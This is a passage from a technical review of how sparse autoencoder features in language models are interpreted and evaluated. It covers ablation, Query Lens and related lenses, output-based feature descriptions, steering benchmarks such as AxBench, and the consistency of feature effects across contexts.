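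The size of the gap is harder to interpret. An ablation removes the decoder direction multiplied by the activation, but Liu and Deng matched the features only on the length of the direction. The passing feature was at its strongest recorded activation, while the comparison feature was only required to be active on the same token and may have been far weaker. There was also no reason to expect the comparison feature to affect a token chosen from the passing feature's list. Measuring the change in the whole output distribution avoids this second problem. The passing features had much larger effects on that measure too, but weak activation in the comparison features could also explain this.

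Liu and Deng also report the absolute size of the logit change, not its sign. The decoder reading predicts that removing the feature will lower the logit, but a rise of the same size would have counted equally. Finally, they tested each feature on one text, the one that activates it most. A later section covers whether the effect is similar on other texts.

### What ablation can't test

Ablation removes what the feature writes, so it tests only claims about the decoder direction. Testing the encoder reading requires changing the input and watching the activation, or looking at the text that activates the feature.

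Liu and Deng acknowledge this and rely on the language-model judge as independent confirmation of the encoder results. But they gave the judge only lists of tokens, so it could confirm that a list such as " Alaska", " Anchorage", " Juneau" has a theme, but not that the feature is active on those words. They also note that Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose output-based descriptions are covered in the next section, tried the encoder projection and dropped it because it scored worse in their pipeline.

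### Features that direct attention

A feature with no coherent token list may still have a specific effect, such as changing where the model attends. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. The dot products between the query and the keys determine how much information the head takes from each position. For example, a feature could change the query so that the head takes more information from an earlier name, without directly raising the logit of any particular token.

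To look for such features, Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer. For features $i$ and $j$ and one head, this gives a query vector $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a score

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. They then applied softmax across all the features $j$, as though every feature in the dictionary were competing for the attention of feature $i$.

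A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention goes to just ten other features. A feature is a key hub if each of the ten features that attend to it most gives it more than 25% of its attention on average.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

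The totals again depend on the thresholds. Lowering the 95% threshold to 50% raises the share of query specialists in Gemma 2 9B to 73%. The competition is also artificial, since only a small fraction of the dictionary is active at once when the model runs. Liu and Deng think Llama's larger dictionary makes the competition harder to win, which may explain part of its lower numbers.

The ablations are more convincing than the counts. In 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did. The median change, measured by KL divergence (zero when two distributions are identical), was 0.010 to 0.246 for query specialists and at most 0.0017 for comparison features. Removing a key hub changed the average attention it received from later positions by only about 0.001 in most layers, but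 that was still more than for the comparison feature in 88% to 98% of pairs. Liu and Deng matched these pairs in the same way as before, so differences in activation could again explain some of the gap.

In Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, features that pass the token tests tend to have weaker attention scores than those that fail, but the two groups overlap a lot. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens can instead have stronger attention scores than the rest. A failing feature may therefore direct attention, but many passing features do too. The analysis covers only the next layer, so it would miss a feature that affects attention further on.

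A direction that plays a role in attention can still have a readable meaning, but a list of next tokens is the wrong place to look for it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space shared by queries and keys into components of a few directions each, and some of these components correspond to semantic categories.

### Query Lens: following a feature through the layers

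A list can also be unreadable because the feature acts through later feedforward and attention blocks, which both of Liu and Deng's token projections ignore. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) includes those blocks in the calculation.

Their tool is the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in a block's input into the resulting change in its output. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that enters a block with Jacobian $J$ leaves it as $\boldsymbol{\delta}+\boldsymbol{\delta}J=\boldsymbol{\delta}(I+J)$, where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. If $m$ blocks come after the feature, its output scores are

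$$\mathbf{d}_i\,(I+J_1)(I+J_2)\cdots(I+J_m)\,W_U .$$

With two blocks, the product expands to $I+J_1+J_2+J_1J_2$. These terms are the direct path, the path through each block alone, and the path through both. The logit lens keeps only $I$. The GPT-2 features that Bloom and Lin studied have eight blocks after them, so there are 256 paths, and their lists reflect only the direct one. Lee and colleagues don't have to compute the paths separately, because automatic differentiation carries the vector through all the blocks in a single pass.

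In the toy example with the "cold" feature, the logit weight for "cold" was 1.4. If ablating the feature at activation 2 caused a later layer to add 1.5 back to the logit, that layer contributes −0.75 per unit of activation, assuming it responds linearly. Query Lens would then give "cold" a score of 1.4 − 0.75 = 0.65.

On the input side, the calculation runs backwards from the encoder direction to the embeddings. It asks which replacement for the current token would increase the feature's activation most. If $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_t$ is the change in embedding from the current token to token $t$, scaled to length 1, and $n$ blocks come before the feature, then the score of $t$ is

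$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_t\,(I+J_1)\cdots(I+J_n)\,\mathbf{e}_i^{\top}.$$

The Jacobians depend on the model's internal state, so computing them requires running the model on some text. Lee and colleagues used about 33,000 tokens from the Pile. When they repeated the calculation for GPT-2 Small on three different samples from the Pile, the resulting lists had 83% to 89% of their combined tokens in common.

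Query Lens can give more clearly related tokens than a direct reading of a feature's weights. For one feature in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, projecting the encoder direction directly onto the embeddings gives "stuff", "grain", "issance", "banks" and other fragments, while Query Lens gives " Food", " grocery", " famine", " supermarket" and " culinary". For a feature in layer 0, the plain decoder reading gives " resil", "soDeliveryDate", " biologist" and " ecology", while Query Lens gives " forestry", " deforestation", " WWF" and " tree".

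### How well the lists match the model's behaviour

A readable list could still be wrong, so Lee and colleagues scored the lists against what the features do. For the input score, they collected at least 20 sentences that activate a feature and took the most strongly activating token from each. The score is the share of those tokens that appear in the method's top 25. Liu and Deng's study lacks this check on the encoder reading.

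For the output score, they amplified the feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and found the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the method's top 25. The table gives averages over features.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input score, encoder onto embeddings | 7.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
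| Input score, Query Lens | 39.3% | 21.8% | 14.1% | 21.7% |
| Output score, decoder onto unembedding | 12.6% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Output score, Query Lens | 15.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

The plain encoder reading in the first row, which is nearly the same calculation as Liu and Deng's input scores, finds hardly any of the tokens that activate these features. In GPT-2, even the *decoder* direction does better, with 11.7%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the features from Gemma 3 and Qwen3 come from layer 5 or later, and Liu and Deng's Llama results suggest that the encoder reading works mainly at the start of a network. Still, the result suggests that people should not use the plain encoder reading outside the earliest layers.

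Query Lens improves input scores several times over, but its gains in output scores are much smaller. An output score of 15% means fewer than four of the 25 most promoted tokens are on the list. Part of the shortfall may come from the test. The Jacobians describe the effect of a very small change in activation, while amplifying a feature is a large change. Input scores are also lowered because a list of 25 tokens can't cover a feature that responds to hundreds of different words.

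Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano rate from 0 to 10 how well each list fitted a single theme. Query Lens raised the average rating for both directions in all four models, for example from 4.9 to 6.0 for decoder lists in GPT-2 and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen3. These gains are clearer than the gains in output score, so a list can become more readable without becoming much more accurate.

Near the end of the network, the simpler method is better. The table shows output scores for a smaller dictionary on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The middle column includes the direct path and the paths through a single block, but not the paths through several blocks.

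| Layer | Logit lens | Paths through at most one block | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to how much the result varies between contexts. They measured the share of the transported vector's average squared length that comes from this variation. With all paths included, the share was 20% for features in layer 22 and 89% for features in layer 7. An early feature thus has no single effect on the output that a list of tokens could summarise well, even when the calculation includes every later block. Features close to the output have little indirect effect, and the extra terms mostly add noise.

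### Tuned and Jacobian lenses

Two related methods replace the chain of blocks with one fitted matrix per layer. The tuned lens uses a learned matrix $A$ and offset $\mathbf{b}$ to turn an intermediate internal state into one that predicts the model's final output. Lee and colleagues tried it on decoder directions, and its output scores were no better than the logit lens's in any of the four models (12.0% against 12.6% in GPT-2 Small). They point out that the matrix was fitted to whole internal states, in which many features are active together, and that a single decoder direction is quite different from such a state. The offset may also hurt the results, since it adds the same scores to every feature's list.

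The Jacobian lens uses a matrix that averages, over many prompts, the effect of a small change at one position on the final states at that position and all later ones (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*). It therefore covers effects on tokens further ahead, which logit weights leave out. Yan and colleagues show that if the internal states followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, this average would equal the best linear prediction of the later final states. Real states aren't Gaussian, and the rest of the network isn't linear. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error were larger in layers further from the output, which may be why the lens works badly in early layers.

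Yan and colleagues apply the Jacobian lens to whole internal states, so its value for single features is still unclear. Like the tuned lens, it is fitted to text, and He and colleagues found that the choice of text can change the tokens such a lens gives. Lee and colleagues' stability check doesn't rule out the same problem for Query Lens, since all three samples came from one corpus.

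## Whether a feature's description predicts what happens when it is amplified

If a feature represents war, raising its activation should make the model write about war, and someone who has read only the feature's description should be able to pick out the resulting text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* to compare descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature with descriptions based on the outputs it promotes.

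### Three kinds of evidence for a description

In each method, a language model (GPT-4o mini) writes a short description of the feature. The methods differ in the evidence it reads:

- MaxAct supplies passages that strongly activate the feature, as most earlier work did.
- VocabProj supplies the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange supplies the tokens whose logits change most, on average, when the experimenters hold the feature at a high activation. They measure this on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each.

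VocabProj covers only the direct path to the output, while TokenChange includes the response of later layers. Both take little computation because neither requires searching a corpus. For the feedforward units of Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a small corpus of 25,000 passages.

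They also combined the methods, either by giving the explainer all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions. One of their features, which is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, shows why a combination might help. Together, these two facts suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

### Separate tests for input and output

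For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's peak activation per sentence is higher, on average, in the first five. One weak activation on one word in the first five is enough if the feature is otherwise inactive. If the feature is inactive on all ten sentences, the description fails, so scores can fall well below 50%.

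For the output test, the experimenters hold the feature at each of four levels, two positive and two negative, while the model continues three short openings such as "I think", giving 12 texts. They produce two more sets of 12 by steering with randomly chosen features, and GPT-4o mini picks the set that fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The experimenters set the levels so that every feature shifts the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount (a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5), because features with larger effects would otherwise be easier to identify.

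The table gives pass rates for Gemma 2 2B, which have margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Description | Residual stream, input | Residual stream, output | Feedforward, input | Feedforward, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 35.1% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 40.3% |
| All evidence at once | 66.6% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
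| Three descriptions joined | 57.7% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |

Guessing inflates the output scores. If the judge answered some questions from the descriptions and guessed the rest, MaxAct's 49.2% would mean that its descriptions were enough to answer about 24% of the questions. The figure would be 35% for VocabProj and 50% for the joined descriptions. For features of the feedforward layers, MaxAct scored barely above chance, so its descriptions of those features carried almost no information about the steered text.

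Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that activating text is the better guide to a feature's input and output evidence the better guide to its output, but the second conclusion doesn't hold in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. There, MaxAct, which uses activating text, scored 44.1% on the output test, while VocabProj and TokenChange, which use output evidence, scored 42.8% and 43.4%. These scores are too close to rank. Combining the evidence helped there too, but only raised the score to about 47%.

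Adding output evidence improved the *input* score by ten points, for less obvious reasons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description gives Gemini more chances to include an activating word. Some of the gain may therefore come from how lenient the test is.

They also read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features side by side, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for only 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, VocabProj gave a broader version of the same concept. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

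### Describing features that seem inactive

MaxAct can't describe a dead feature, one that is never active in the corpus. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features are dead. VocabProj and TokenChange still work on these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that appear dead on Neuronpedia and used the two methods to construct prompts that might activate them. The prompts for each feature were 150 sentences from Gemini and 1,450 strings of tokens from the feature's own lists.

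Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the feedforward features. For example, one feature promoted tokens about games and players. It activated on a line about "player agency" and branching narratives, and amplifying it made the model write about games. A feature can therefore appear dead simply because the sampled text contained nothing that activates it.

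This case is better than most. In 73% of the successes, the prompt that activated the feature was a single token after the beginning-of-text marker, and Gemini's sentences worked in only 12%. Each feature had 1,600 attempts, and any activation counted as a success, however weak. A control with tokens from *other* features' lists would show how many of these features respond to almost any sufficiently odd prompt.

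### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues, whose detection and fuzzing tests use activating text, also developed a score based on steering. They take passages that activate a feature and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active. The model then continues the passage while they add to the feature's activation at that token and every later one. A scorer model reads the text produced with steering and the text produced without it. The intervention score is the average amount by which steering raises the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the explanation. If steering raised the explanation's probability from 1% to 4%, for example, that passage would contribute $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, to the average.

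Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, this one sets the steering strength separately for each feature to reach a fixed KL divergence. But it starts steering where the feature is already active, which is closer to normal conditions than amplifying the feature after "I think". The passages come evenly from five bands of activation strength, and the explainer and the scorer use different passages.

Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between an explanation's scores on activating text and its intervention score, so a high detection score is no reason to expect that steering with the feature will produce the described concept. One explanation, from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is that some features mainly respond to the input while others mainly affect the output.

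### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues start from the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for a feature, a set we can call $L$. The input score works like the one Lee and colleagues used for Query Lens. If $T$ contains the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences, then

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T : t\in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on "In my experience," with and without steering. Steering adds $s\,a_{\max}$ to the feature's activation, where $a_{\max}$ is the activation of whichever feature is strongest at that point and $s$ is the steering factor, here 10. They find the token in $L$ that the model ranks highest, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

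$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{original}},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The rank hardly matters in practice. With 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a rank of 1,000 lowers $P$ by only 0.4%. The output score is therefore close to the probability that the steered model gives to its favourite token in $L$. A feature that raised thousands of tokens slightly, like the partition features in GPT-2, would score near zero.

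Despite its name, the input score also depends on the decoder direction. A feature that reliably detected commas but promoted nouns would score zero. A high score means that the tokens that activate the feature also have high logit weights. Because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, one would expect this of a feature that records the current token.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, output scores were much higher and input scores fell to nearly zero. Features in between tended to score low on both.

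Few features have both a high input score and a high output score, although the study gives no percentage. In a plot of the two scores, most features lie close to one of the axes. The few exceptions behave oddly when amplified. One has "contact" as its top token, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, and amplifying it makes the model write "lenses". Amplifying another, for forms of "have", produces "been". In both cases, the model continues as though the feature's word had just appeared in the text.

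### A feature that detects without promoting

Feature 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has five forms of "primary" as its top tokens. These are also usually the tokens that activate it, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at a low strength after the opening "She saw a", the model wrote about a woman dressed in black. At a medium strength, it wrote about a teacher responsible for teaching the woman's son. At a high strength, it repeated "school" over and over.

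By contrast, feature 8827 in layer 22 has top tokens for "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. At a high strength, the text also broke down, repeating "hair".

A reader who labelled feature 9508 "primary" from its activating text would correctly describe what activates it but would wrongly expect steering to produce the word. Arad and colleagues classify the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect. That seems too strict, since "teacher" and "teaching" are plausible associations of "primary". The feature may affect the topic in a way that a list of 20 tokens doesn't capture.

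A feature for "engineers" in layer 11 has an input score of 0.76 and an output score of 0, and its steered text is about buying shoes. This is weaker evidence than the "primary" example, which covers several steering strengths. The text about shoes comes from a steering factor of only 0.2, the weakest setting, while the example for a successful "profile" feature uses 4.

### Selecting features by output score

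Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score identifies good features for steering by generating 50 short texts per feature and counting how often tokens from $L$ appeared. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting random subsets of the same size did not raise the average. Choosing late layers did not fully explain the gain either, because selecting by output score within those layers raised the average from about 0.8 to the same level.

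The method partly guarantees this result, since the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. A feature that makes "hair" likely after one neutral opening will probably also do so after others. The experiment shows that the effect carries over to other openings and to longer texts, but it provides little evidence about whether the feature matches a concept specified independently.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, provides a better test because it starts from a written concept. A steered model has to follow an instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating lowers it sharply. For example, ratings of 0.3, 1.8 and 1.8 give a score of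 about 0.68, although their average is 1.3.

Wu and colleagues found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders. The table gives their scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, followed by the scores from Arad and colleagues' runs.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to internal states | 0.777 | 0.764 |
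| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled text | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection, Wu and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Autoencoder feature, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
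| Autoencoder feature, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Choosing the feature whose activation best detects the concept did not help, which supports Arad and colleagues' distinction between detecting a concept and promoting it. Filtering by output score did help, but by less than the "nearly threefold" improvement they report. They got that figure by comparing their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' original scores. In their own runs, filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The rest of the reported improvement comes from rerunning the benchmark, perhaps because the sampled instructions or the judge's ratings differed.

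The filtered features beat ReFT-r1 in layer 31 but not in layer 20, and prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered features in both layers. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because filtering discards every concept whose feature has a low output score, while the averages for the other methods include those concepts. The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method. Filtering leaves no feature for steering towards the discarded concepts, so although better selection addresses part of AxBench's criticism, it doesn't show that autoencoders can steer towards an arbitrary concept as well as the alternatives can.

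Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and autoencoders then came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. But this gives up one of the main attractions of autoencoders, which is that they need no labelled examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features whose activations are most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

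### Descriptions from the decoder direction alone

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to put a decoder direction into words without seeing activating text or a list of tokens. While the model reads a fixed request for an explanation, they add the direction to its internal states at one layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\bar n\,\hat{\mathbf{d}},$$

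where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the states and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. They then fine-tune the later layers to produce the feature's explanation from Neuronpedia. The intervention resembles steering, except that the model learns to name the direction.

A language model judged whether the new explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's for features left out of training. The table shows how often they agreed for Gemma 3 models after training on 12,000 features, with the layer in brackets.

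| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19.6% (7) | 18.7% (13) | 8.9% (17) | 3.9% (22) |
| 4B | 32.9% (9) | 29.4% (17) | 21.9% (22) | 11.2% (29) |
| 27B | 48.1% (16) | 39.4% (31) | 40.3% (40) | 24.5% (53) |

With 48,000 training features, agreement for layer 16 of the 27B model rose to 52.3%, compared with 1.6% for the same model without fine-tuning. The trained model also reached 64.4% agreement on a smaller layer-16 dictionary that was not used in training. These rates are for features that passed a filter for coherent examples and well-supported explanations, so they would probably be lower for a whole dictionary.

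The results show that a decoder direction often contains enough information to recover what activates the feature, but not that the explanations predict steered text, because Neuronpedia's explanations come from activating examples. Meng and colleagues present their method as a way to get beyond superficial explanations of this kind, yet they train the model to reproduce them. The trained model's explanations are sometimes better than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that is consistently most active on "forever", Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's is "forever".

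Agreement tends to be lower in later layers. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because fewer layers remain to process the added direction. Another possibility is that the decoder directions of late features point towards what the features promote rather than what activates them, as Arad and colleagues found in Gemma 2. An accurate description of the direction could then be marked wrong. Each layer also has its own dictionary, so the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

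### Why a description and the steered text disagree

The simplest reason for a failed prediction is a poor description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test can isolate this by changing only the description while keeping the feature and the steered texts the same. In Gemma's residual stream, replacing MaxAct with the joined descriptions raised the score from 49.2% to 66.9%. After allowing for guesses, that is a net gain of about a quarter of the features. Those features already had a recognisable effect, but the description from activating text had missed it.

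Other features may only detect something, in which case no description of their input would predict the steered text. This is harder to establish. A low output score isn't enough, because it covers only 20 tokens chosen by the direct path, and a feature can also act through later layers or by directing attention. TokenChange is a better check because it measures changes across the whole vocabulary. If descriptions based on those changes also fail to predict the steered text at several moderate steering strengths, the feature is more likely to be a pure detector. Even then, it may have an effect in certain contexts that is lost in the average.

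The steering strength may be far outside the feature's normal range. If a feature's effect on a token's logit stays linear, its effect on the token's odds grows exponentially, so a feature that multiplies the odds by 2.7 at its usual peak would multiply them by about 22,000 at ten times that activation. The factor of 10 in Arad and colleagues' output score is relative to the strongest feature at that point, so a feature that is typically weak can be amplified by even more than ten times its usual peak. A high output score may therefore reflect an effect that is negligible on ordinary text.

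Amplifying a feature too strongly can also produce misleading support for its description. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubled their upper KL target to 1, a feature described as concerning purchases made the model repeat "purchase" dozens of times. A judge could easily match that text to the description. Overall scores on 800 features were similar at the higher target, but they kept the lower levels because such text did not reflect the model's probable behaviour. Comparing the steered activation with the feature's highest activation on real text would reveal this problem, and removing the feature where it is normally active avoids it.

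## How logits change when one feature is removed in many contexts

Liu and Deng ablated each feature only on the text that activates it most, so their results don't show whether the feature has the same effect on other text. If a feature raises the logit of "ice" in one passage and of "war" in another, a description of its output based on the first passage would be wrong for the second.

### How many tokens one ablation affects

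Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how concentrated the effect of an ablation is. They reasoned that if a model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect few tokens. In GPT-2 Small, they ablated the features after layer 8 one at a time and recorded the change in every logit over 16 positions, starting no earlier than the ablated one. At each position they subtracted the median change, as Bricken and colleagues did with logit weights. If $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the resulting numbers, the effective number of affected tokens is

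$$\left(\frac{\sum_t |a_t|}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}\right)^2 .$$

With five tokens, logit changes of (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) give a value of 1, changes of (2, 2, 0, 0, 0) give 2, and uneven changes of (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) give 1.8. Dividing this value by the number of tokens gives a fraction, and a small fraction means the effect is sparse.

Ablating single features scored 10% to 14%, whereas ablating single entries of the residual stream scored about 60%, close to the 64% expected of random vectors. Effects were sparser in dictionaries with more features active at a time, until the number of active features reached 512, not far below the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The effects of features are sparse only by comparison, since 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens per position.

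The measure also scores each ablation separately, so a feature that affects only "apple" in one context and only "car" in another would score as perfectly sparse in both.

### Comparing the effects of one feature across contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the effects themselves. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, works on one feature at a time:

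1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active. A context is a prompt and a position in it.
2. Replace the internal state at that position with the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, run the rest of the model, and record the logits.
3. Repeat the run with the feature removed, using $\hat{\mathbf{x}}-f_i\mathbf{d}_i$.
4. Subtract the first set of logits from the second. This gives one vector per context, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.
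5. Scale each vector to length 1 and compare the directions.

Both runs start from the reconstruction, so the autoencoder's error doesn't count as an effect of the feature. The drawback is that neither run uses the model's original state.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. If removing a feature changes their logits by (2, 0) in one context and (1, 0) in another, the changes differ in size but have the same direction. If the changes are instead (2, 0) and (0, 2), their directions are perpendicular. Their average, (1, 1), matches neither change and would leave the probabilities the same, because it raises both logits equally.

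For many contexts, the researchers compute the cosine similarity $K_{ab}=\mathbf{v}_a\cdot\mathbf{v}_b$ for every pair of scaled vectors. They average it over pairs of different contexts to measure how closely the effects share one direction. This average is 1 for the first pair above and 0 for the second.

The eigenvalues of the table $K$, in descending order $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, show how many dimensions the effects need. The share that $k$ dimensions can account for is

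$$S_k=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots}.$$

For the first pair, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so one dimension accounts for everything. For the second pair, they are 1 and 1, so each dimension accounts for half and both are needed. The table lists the labels in the order the method tries them, with the main requirements for each.

| Label | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| One shared direction | Average similarity of at least 0.80 |
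| One axis | One dimension accounts for at least 80%, with at least 15% of contexts pointing each way |
| Several directions | Two to four stable clusters, each with an average similarity of at least 0.70 |
| Low-dimensional | 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions account for at least 90%, or 2 to 4 account for at least 80% of the variation around the average direction |
| Diffuse | None of the above, with effects spread over many dimensions |

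A feature needs at least eight usable contexts to get any of these labels. Some features have enough contexts but fit no label, and Hoang and colleagues call their geometry undefined.

The first requirement is strict. If each effect combines a shared direction with unrelated variation, an average similarity of 0.80 means each effect has a cosine of about 0.89 with the shared direction. A feature with an average similarity of 0.70 would fail even though its effects would have a cosine of about 0.84 with that direction.

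Gao and colleagues subtract a common shift from the logits, but Hoang and colleagues don't. Without this subtraction, in a vocabulary of two tokens, logit changes of (2, 0) and (0, −2) count as perpendicular even though they have the same effect on the probabilities. In a large vocabulary, the difference in method matters only if an ablation shifts most logits together.

### Stored facts and operations on the prompt

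Hoang and colleagues expected the result to depend on a feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it relates to fixed information, such as Paris being in France, and pointer-like if it supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier phrase.

The experiments used activations from Gemma 2 2B after layer 12, about halfway through the network, and three types of autoencoder: ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK. Each dictionary had about 65,000 features. For value-like features, the experiments used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and an automatic procedure to select features that change the country without changing other facts about the city.

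For pointer-like features, the researchers used four tasks: copying from random word sequences, matching made-up labels to trigger words, completing rules about fictional categories, and translating words after a few examples. The translation task is a hybrid because the answer also depends on stored vocabulary. Each task had 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. The researchers kept features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts and applied a similar requirement within groups of related prompts.

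| | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 | 239 |
| Enough usable contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |
| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| One axis or several directions | 12 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Low-dimensional | 1,078 | 424 | 530 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 | 74 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 | 159 |

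(The pointer-like column counts a feature again for each task that selected it. The low-dimensional row includes eight value-like features whose effects lie close to one line but fit neither of the two rows above.)

Consistent one-directional effects are rare in both groups. They occur in 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough contexts (0.2%) and 3 of the 239 pointer-like features (1.3%), so value-like features are no more likely to have them. However, low-dimensional effects are more common among value-like features, occurring in 14% to 36% of them, depending on the autoencoder, compared with about 1% of pointer-like features.

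More than half of the value-like features and two-thirds of the pointer-like ones have undefined geometry, and Hoang and colleagues limit their claims to the rest. The selection is also loose. The value-like set for the ReLU autoencoder contains a fifth of the dictionary, so many of its members may have little to do with countries. The pointer-like features are active on nearly every prompt in a task, and features that common might have diffuse effects regardless of their role. Repeating the analysis on other features that are active equally often on the same prompts would test this.

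A diffuse effect can still follow a consistent rule. Suppose removing a copying feature changes the logits of "apple" and "car" by (−2, 0) when the right answer is "apple" and by (0, −2) when it is "car". These changes are perpendicular, but both lower the right answer's logit by 2. "Promotes the word to be copied" would therefore describe the feature better than a list of promoted tokens.

### How a fixed decoder direction produces varying effects

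Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$, so the change at the point of ablation varies only in size. The resulting change in the logits also varies in direction, because the later layers respond differently in different contexts.

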